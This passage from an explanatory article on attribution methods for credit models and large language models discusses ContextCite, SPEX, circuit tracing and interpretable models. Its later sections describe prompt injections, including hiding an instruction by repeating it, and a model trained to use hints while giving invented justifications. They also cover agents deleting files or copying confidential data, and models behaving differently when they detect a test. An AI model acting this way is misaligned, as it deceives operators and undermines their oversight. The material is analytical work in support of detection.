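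That suggestion describes a counterfactual explanation. For the refused loan applicant, it might read: "Your salary and savings together came to 0.3, and with your repayment record you needed more than 0.375." This gives the applicant the rule that decided the case, a figure to check and a way to reverse the decision. SHAP scores of −0.08 for salary and −0.32 for savings provide none of these without further explanation.

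Companies may object that the details are a trade secret. The law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* (2025) that the ruling requires companies to disclose the claimed secret to a court or supervisory authority, which assesses what the person may see. The court or authority can demand access and so also has a chance to compare the explanation with the model, which CK could not do.

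A ranked list of factors can therefore satisfy Regulation B if it accurately names the principal ones. It probably doesn't meet the European standard, because it doesn't explain how the company used the data or what would have changed the result. National courts will have to settle how much detail is enough. A lender could come much closer to the European standard by adding the applicant's values, the group it compared the applicant with, and at least one change that would have led to approval, which it has confirmed by querying the model.

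## Attribution in large language models

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky, LaVictoire and Critch, 2016) considers these methods as a way to help a person judge the work of a highly capable AI system. It gives the example of a system trained to write novels, which could plagiarize a book by rewording it, and even a more intelligent overseer might not notice. Knowing the system's reasons could help, so the paper lists LIME, Baehrens and colleagues' gradients, and the influence measures of Datta and colleagues and of Štrumbelj and Kononenko. But Taylor and colleagues thought it unclear whether "black-box methods will scale" to highly capable systems. They added that research on transparency had not yet dealt with systems that might manipulate their supervisors.

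### What changes when the model writes text

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. A prompt that includes a long report can contain tens of thousands of tokens, so analysts usually score whole sentences, paragraphs or documents rather than individual tokens.

A language model's output is a sequence, so there is no single class probability to explain. Analysts usually use the probability that the model would write the same response again, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. They remove part of the prompt and measure how far this probability falls. The model can score a finished response in one pass. However, the probability depends on wording as well as meaning. If the original response is "Paris" and removing a sentence makes the model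 more likely to answer "It is Paris" instead, the probability of the original response falls even though the answer is the same. The analyst also needs access to token probabilities, which not every commercial service provides.

Words also change each other's effects. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a film review that says "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that give each word a single score rate both "never" and "fails" as positive, but "fails" is positive only because of "never". Masking "never" makes the model's rating negative. An analyst can't check every combination of words, because 100 words contain about 75 million groups of five.

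Each query also takes a lot of computation, because the model has billions of parameters. The original test of LIME used 15,000 samples to explain one short review, and running that many queries on a large model would be impractical for most users.

### A sparse linear model of the context

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, adapt LIME's idea to the documents that a model receives along with a question, known as the context. Their method takes the model's response and explains it in four steps:

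1. Split the context into sentences, and delete a random selection, with every possible selection equally likely.
2. Compute the probability p that the model gives to its original response with the shortened context, and convert it to log(p/(1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit.
3. Repeat this n times.
4. Fit a linear formula to the results with the Lasso. Each sentence's coefficient is its score.

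The method weights all selections equally, so it has no kernel width and resembles LIME with a very wide kernel. It therefore gives the loan applicant's salary and savings the credit that removing one feature at a time misses.

The Lasso keeps the number of model passes low because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues explained a response about the weather in Antarctica with 32 shortened contexts, although the full context had 98 sentences. Removing each sentence in turn would have taken 98 passes. *AttriBoT* (2024) reduces the computation needed for one-at-a-time removal, for example by substituting a smaller model for the large one, but finds that smaller substitutes give less faithful scores.

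Cohen-Wang and colleagues measure accuracy by deleting new random selections of sentences, predicting the effects from the scores, and computing the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects. On question answering and news summaries, ContextCite needed only 32 passes to match or beat one-at-a-time removal, gradients, attention weights and similarity of meaning. Attention weights came close on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) tested ContextCite on three models, including newer ones, and found correlations between 0.77 and 0.97. They warn that this measure favours ContextCite because it fits its scores to the same kind of deletion.

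A high score means that a sentence led the model to make a statement, not that the sentence supports it, so a sentence the model misread should still score highly. To check Llama-3-8B's answers, Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave the model only the highest-scoring sentences and asked it whether its answer followed from them. This separated correct answers from wrong ones substantially better than giving it the whole context.

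### Groups of words that act together

A linear formula can't represent "never fails", or the loan applicant's salary and savings. SPEX adds terms for groups of features by writing the model's output as

f = Σ F(T) × (−1)^(number of features in T that are present)

where the sum covers every group T, and F(T) is the weight of that group. For the loan model with features either present or set to 0, the weights are:

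| Group | Weight F(T) |
|---|---|
| no features | 0.7 |
| salary | −0.2 |
| savings | −0.2 |
| record | −0.1 |
| salary and savings | −0.2 |
| the other three groups | 0 |

When all three features are present, the single-feature terms change sign and the pair's term does not, so the score is 0.7 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.1 − 0.2 = 1. The single-feature terms account for only 69% of the variation in the score over the eight versions of the file. The term for salary and savings accounts for the other 31%, and shows that the two together add less to the score than the sum of their separate effects.

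SPEX depends on most of these weights being close to zero, as three of the eight are here. It masks features in structured patterns so that the results can be combined into sums of a few weights each. When a sum contains only one large weight, shifting the patterns changes the sum's sign in a way that identifies the group of features with that weight. The calculation uses the same kind of code that lets a receiver recover a message from a noisy signal.

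SPEX, a method by Kang and colleagues, explained inputs with up to about 1,000 features, while earlier methods for finding interactions between features could handle only about 20. It predicted how randomly masking features would change the model's output up to 20% better than methods that give each feature a single score. But it needs about 20,000 model queries for an input with 100 features, and it can fail if many groups of features influence the output.

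*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the computation by using another regularity. When a large group of words matters, the smaller groups inside it usually matter too, just as salary and savings have their own terms in the table. Boosted decision trees learn such nested patterns from relatively few examples. ProxySPEX fits these trees to the model's outputs on randomly masked inputs, converts them into group weights, and keeps the largest. About 200 weights were enough in the two tasks examined.

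ProxySPEX matched SPEX with about a tenth of the queries and predicted outputs roughly 15% to 25% better than a sparse linear fit. In these tests, an input with 100 features would take between 1,300 and 5,300 queries, at least 40 times as many as ContextCite's 32. That many queries is easier to justify for investigating one serious failure than for routine answers. Both methods are tested on inputs with about half the features missing, so a good result doesn't guarantee accurate predictions for small edits to the full text.

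Kang and colleagues used SPEX to investigate a failure in GPT-4o mini, a model whose weights are not public. They changed the well-known trolley problem so that the trolley was heading away from the people on the track. The model still answered incorrectly 92.1% of the time when asked whether to pull the lever. SHAP scored the two occurrences of "trolley" as the most harmful. SPEX found a harmful interaction between both occurrences and the words "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle. An analyst could test this by rewriting the story with a different vehicle.

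### Gradients inside a transformer

Most large language models are transformers. In each layer, attention copies information between token positions, and then a small network called an MLP processes each position separately. An input gradient is easy to compute, but it gives each token many numbers, one for every entry in the vector that represents the token. To get one score per token, analysts have to combine these numbers, for example by adding up their absolute values, or by multiplying each one by the matching entry in the vector and adding up the results.

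Relevance propagation, which passes an image network's output back layer by layer, needs new rules for transformers. Attention multiplies one computed quantity by another, and normalization steps divide by the size of the signal, so it isn't obvious how to split the relevance among the inputs. A common solution is to hold the attention weights and normalization factors at their values for the current prompt. Attention then adds up information from earlier positions in fixed proportions, and each position can receive its share of relevance. The resulting scores show what information the model moved, but not why it attended to one word rather than another.

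Attribution patching applies gradients to parts inside the model. Suppose an analyst has two prompts, one asking for the capital of France and the other for the capital of Italy. In ordinary activation patching, the analyst copies one internal value from the second run into the first and measures how much the answer changes. This takes a separate pass for each value. Attribution patching estimates all the changes at once:

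estimated change = (value in the second run − value in the first run) × gradient in the first run

Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effects of patching thousands of internal values. But each estimate is a straight-line approximation from a single point, so it has the saturation problem. For the loan applicant with full marks, the estimated effect of replacing both salary and savings with 0 is 0, although the score would actually drop by 0.8. Analysts can use the estimates to choose which parts to actually patch, but they may never test a part whose estimate is wrongly 0.

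### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes the intermediate steps between prompt and output. A transformer's internal values are hard to interpret, so the method trains another network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the MLPs. The transcoder has a very large number of units, but only a few are active at once. People can often describe a unit by looking at the texts that activate it. Researchers also call these units "features", though they are not parts of the input.

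For one prompt, the method then holds the attention patterns and normalization factors fixed and keeps the same units active. As *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains, the model is then linear around that input, so a simple product gives the direct effect of a source s on a target t:

A(s→t) = aₛ × w(s→t)

Here aₛ is the source's activity on this prompt, and w(s→t) is the fixed weight between them. The sources and targets form a graph that runs from the input tokens through the units to the possible outputs. "Error nodes" represent whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. For example, if the prompt asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the graph might connect "Dallas" to units for Texas and those units to "Austin".

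The full graph is too large to read. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) keeps only the units that together account for 80% of the effect on the output, and the connections that account for 95% of the effect between units. People still have to group and interpret what remains. The *circuit-tracer* software lets them check an interpretation by changing a unit's value and observing how the output changes.

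An attribution graph is a local linear model like LIME's surrogate, but it is derived from the network's calculation on one prompt rather than fitted to many altered prompts, so it can miss what would happen if the prompt changed. In the earlier loan network that computes the "min" with a single ReLU, the ReLU is off for the applicant with full marks, so the graph has no connection from salary or savings to the score. The graph describes the calculation correctly but doesn't show that losing both would change the score.

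According to Neuronpedia, a platform for sharing interpretability research, the first studies found mechanisms for multi-step reasoning, planning and holding back false answers in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Several other groups have since built their own versions of the method and reproduced many of the findings on open models, including Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B, which are far smaller than the strongest models in use. Anthropic released its tools publicly in May 2025 and says the graphs only partially reveal the steps behind an output.

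### Tests with a known cause

Prompt injections provide a clear test of context attribution. An attacker hides an instruction in a web page or document, such as an order to ignore all previous instructions, and the model follows it. Because the instruction caused the response, it should get the highest score. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on handwritten attacks and on attacks generated by an optimization program, and it ranked the injected text first more than 95% of the time.

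This is strong evidence for a cause that acts alone. An attacker could make the instruction harder to find by repeating it. If one copy is enough and the document contains six, each copy makes a difference only when the other five are missing. Random deletion removes those five once in 32 selections, so each copy would get about 1/32 of the credit that a single copy would get (ignoring the conversion to log-odds). Removing one copy at a time would show no effect.

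Trinh and colleagues studied another kind of substitute, a fact that the model both reads in its context and already remembers from training. They gave models 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, each with six passages. Three came from a collection they later used for further training, and three from a collection they held back. The table gives their results for Qwen3-32B.

| Method | Correlation with effects of deletion | Top passage sufficient and necessary | Agreement of rankings before and after training |
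|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.77 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| AttriBoT | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| TracLLM | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| TokenShapley | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.46 |

The first column comes from a separate question-answering dataset, HotpotQA. The second combines the accuracy that the top-ranked passage restores by itself with the accuracy that the model loses without it. A value of 1 in the last column would mean identical rankings. ContextCite predicts the effects of deletions best here, but TracLLM, which searches long contexts by removing parts of them, is better at finding a passage that the model needs to answer correctly.

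After the extra training, scores fell for the three methods that measure changes in the response's probability. Trinh and colleagues call this unfaithful because the passages still support the answer. But if the model already learned a fact in training, deleting the passage doesn't change the response, so a score near zero correctly measures the effect of deletion. Memory and context can substitute for each other, but the analyst can delete only the context.

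An operator could still mistake a passage that confirms the answer for an irrelevant one. Trinh and colleagues also tested whether the scores could identify passages from the training collection. The best result was 52%, against 50% for guessing. Their labels are imperfect, since nobody outside the companies knows what the models originally learned, but a result this close to chance gives no reason to use the scores for this purpose.

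Checking an attribution graph against a known answer requires a model whose mechanism is understood. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* uses a small logical model whose steps are known. The transcoder replaced a multi-step calculation with a sum of one-step shortcuts. Its outputs were correct, but its graph did not show the intermediate steps. The usual training penalty on active units can encourage this, because a shortcut needs no units for the intermediate steps.

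Two ReLUs can compute the absolute value of a number exactly, but a note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread shows that a transcoder can match their outputs by a different mechanism. Sundararajan and colleagues wanted two networks with the same outputs to get the same attributions, which makes sense if only behaviour matters. Attribution graphs are supposed to show how the network reaches its output, so matching its behaviour is not enough. Changing a unit inside the real model is a better test, because the transcoder's mechanism and the original one may respond differently.

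### Training a model to be interpretable

In August 2026, a team at Guide Labs, including Julius Adebayo, whose earlier studies exposed several failures of saliency maps, argued in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) that developers should stop relying on explanations added after training. They say that ordinary training does not require a model to have parts that people understand or to respond sensibly to missing inputs. They require an attribution to predict the effect of changing the model or its input, and they require those changes to be of a kind that occurred in training. In their view, gradients fail the first requirement because they measure the effect of tiny changes, while common methods that replace parts of the input fail the second because the altered inputs are unfamiliar to the model.

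Their own model, Steerling-8B, has eight billion parameters and learns to fill in missing tokens. It therefore often sees a special marker that stands for a missing token, and this marker serves as the reference input. Another part of the model represents the text as a combination of concepts, including more than 33,000 that a separate system had labelled in the training data. The score for each output token is an exact sum:

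token score = labelled concepts + unlabelled concepts + remainder

An operator can see how much each concept contributed to the output and can strengthen or weaken that concept without retraining the model. The model can also retrieve training passages similar to its output, though Madsen and colleagues do not claim that those passages caused it.

They trained models over a thousandfold range of computing power and found that the concepts reduced performance by a small, roughly fixed amount. Their measures of interpretability improved with scale. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. This is good evidence that interpretability need not reduce performance more as models grow, although the largest model tested is still small by current standards.

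The guarantees are limited. The concept sum explains the last step exactly, but not how the layers below computed which concepts were present. By the team's measure, concepts carried about 88% of the model's output, but that figure includes concepts that nobody has labelled. A labelled concept can also contain more than its label suggests, as in Madsen and colleagues' example of a "sports" concept that carries information about gender.

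Steerling-8B computes input attributions with integrated gradients, which move each token's representation gradually from the missing-token marker to the actual word. Training covers the two ends of this path but not mixtures such as 40% marker and 60% word, although Madsen and colleagues describe the states along the path as covered by training. Replacing a token with the marker outright and measuring the change would avoid this problem.

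The case for post-hoc methods is also stronger for text than for images. Deleting a whole document from a prompt usually leaves an ordinary prompt, so the model's response is less likely to be an artefact than when part of a photograph is greyed out. Most operators use models that somebody else trained. They can't add concepts to such a model, but they may be able to query it, as Kang and colleagues did with GPT-4o mini. An operator needs to explain only the model that made the decision, even if, as Madsen and colleagues object, two equally accurate models can have different explanations. Deletion is also a useful independent check on the attributions that an interpretable model supplies.

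### Long reasoning and tasks with many steps

Many models now write pages of reasoning before they answer, so it is no longer clear which output to explain. If the analyst scores only the final answer and keeps the reasoning fixed, the documents may appear irrelevant, because the reasoning already contains the conclusion. If the analyst scores the reasoning as well, small changes in the probability of its wording dominate the score. For example, if deleting a sentence from the documents makes each token of a 10,000-token response 0.1% less probable, the probability of the whole response falls by a factor of about 22,000, even if the model would still reach the same answer.

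The analyst can instead have the model reason again after each deletion and check whether the answer changes. This addresses the right question, but each query requires generating pages of text, and the model's answer may vary between runs even when nothing is deleted. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) is part of newer work that looks for causes within the reasoning itself.

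Reading a model's reasoning is no substitute for attribution. In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar trained a small model to use hints about the answers to multiple-choice questions without admitting it. The model was right 98% of the time with hints and 38% without them, but its reasoning never mentioned a hint and gave invented justifications instead. Removing the hint and having the model answer again exposes its influence, but only if the analyst thinks to remove it.

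Taylor and colleagues discuss a proposal to have a system produce a report along with each action, such as a list of the books that a new novel borrows from. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) studies a modern version, in which a model ends its answer by naming the sources it relied on. The user sees the answer and this statement, but not the reasoning. The statement can leave out a source that influenced the answer (an omission error) or name one that didn't (a false attribution). Counting these errors requires a separate measure of influence, so the statement can't replace tests that change the input.

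Causes are harder to trace when a model acts as an agent, using tools over many steps, because its actions change what it reads later. Suppose an agent reads a malicious web page at step 3, writes itself a note, and deletes a file at step 40 because of that note. An attribution for step 40 would correctly highlight the note, but the operator would need a second attribution, for the note itself, to find the web page. *Tokengeist* (2026) addresses this problem of tracing attributions across the turns of an agent's conversation.

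An aim that the model acquired in training is even harder to find, because it is stored in the weights and can't be removed by deleting part of the prompt. If an agent would copy confidential files whatever its instructions said, deleting any one instruction has no effect, and every instruction gets a score near zero. The attribution would be faithful, but the operator would learn nothing about the aim from it. A capable model might also recognize a prompt with missing passages as a test and behave differently, much as the discriminatory classifier mentioned earlier behaved fairly on KernelSHAP's artificial inputs. An operator investigating such an aim needs to compare the agent's behaviour over whole tasks, in situations that the agent can't easily distinguish from real use.
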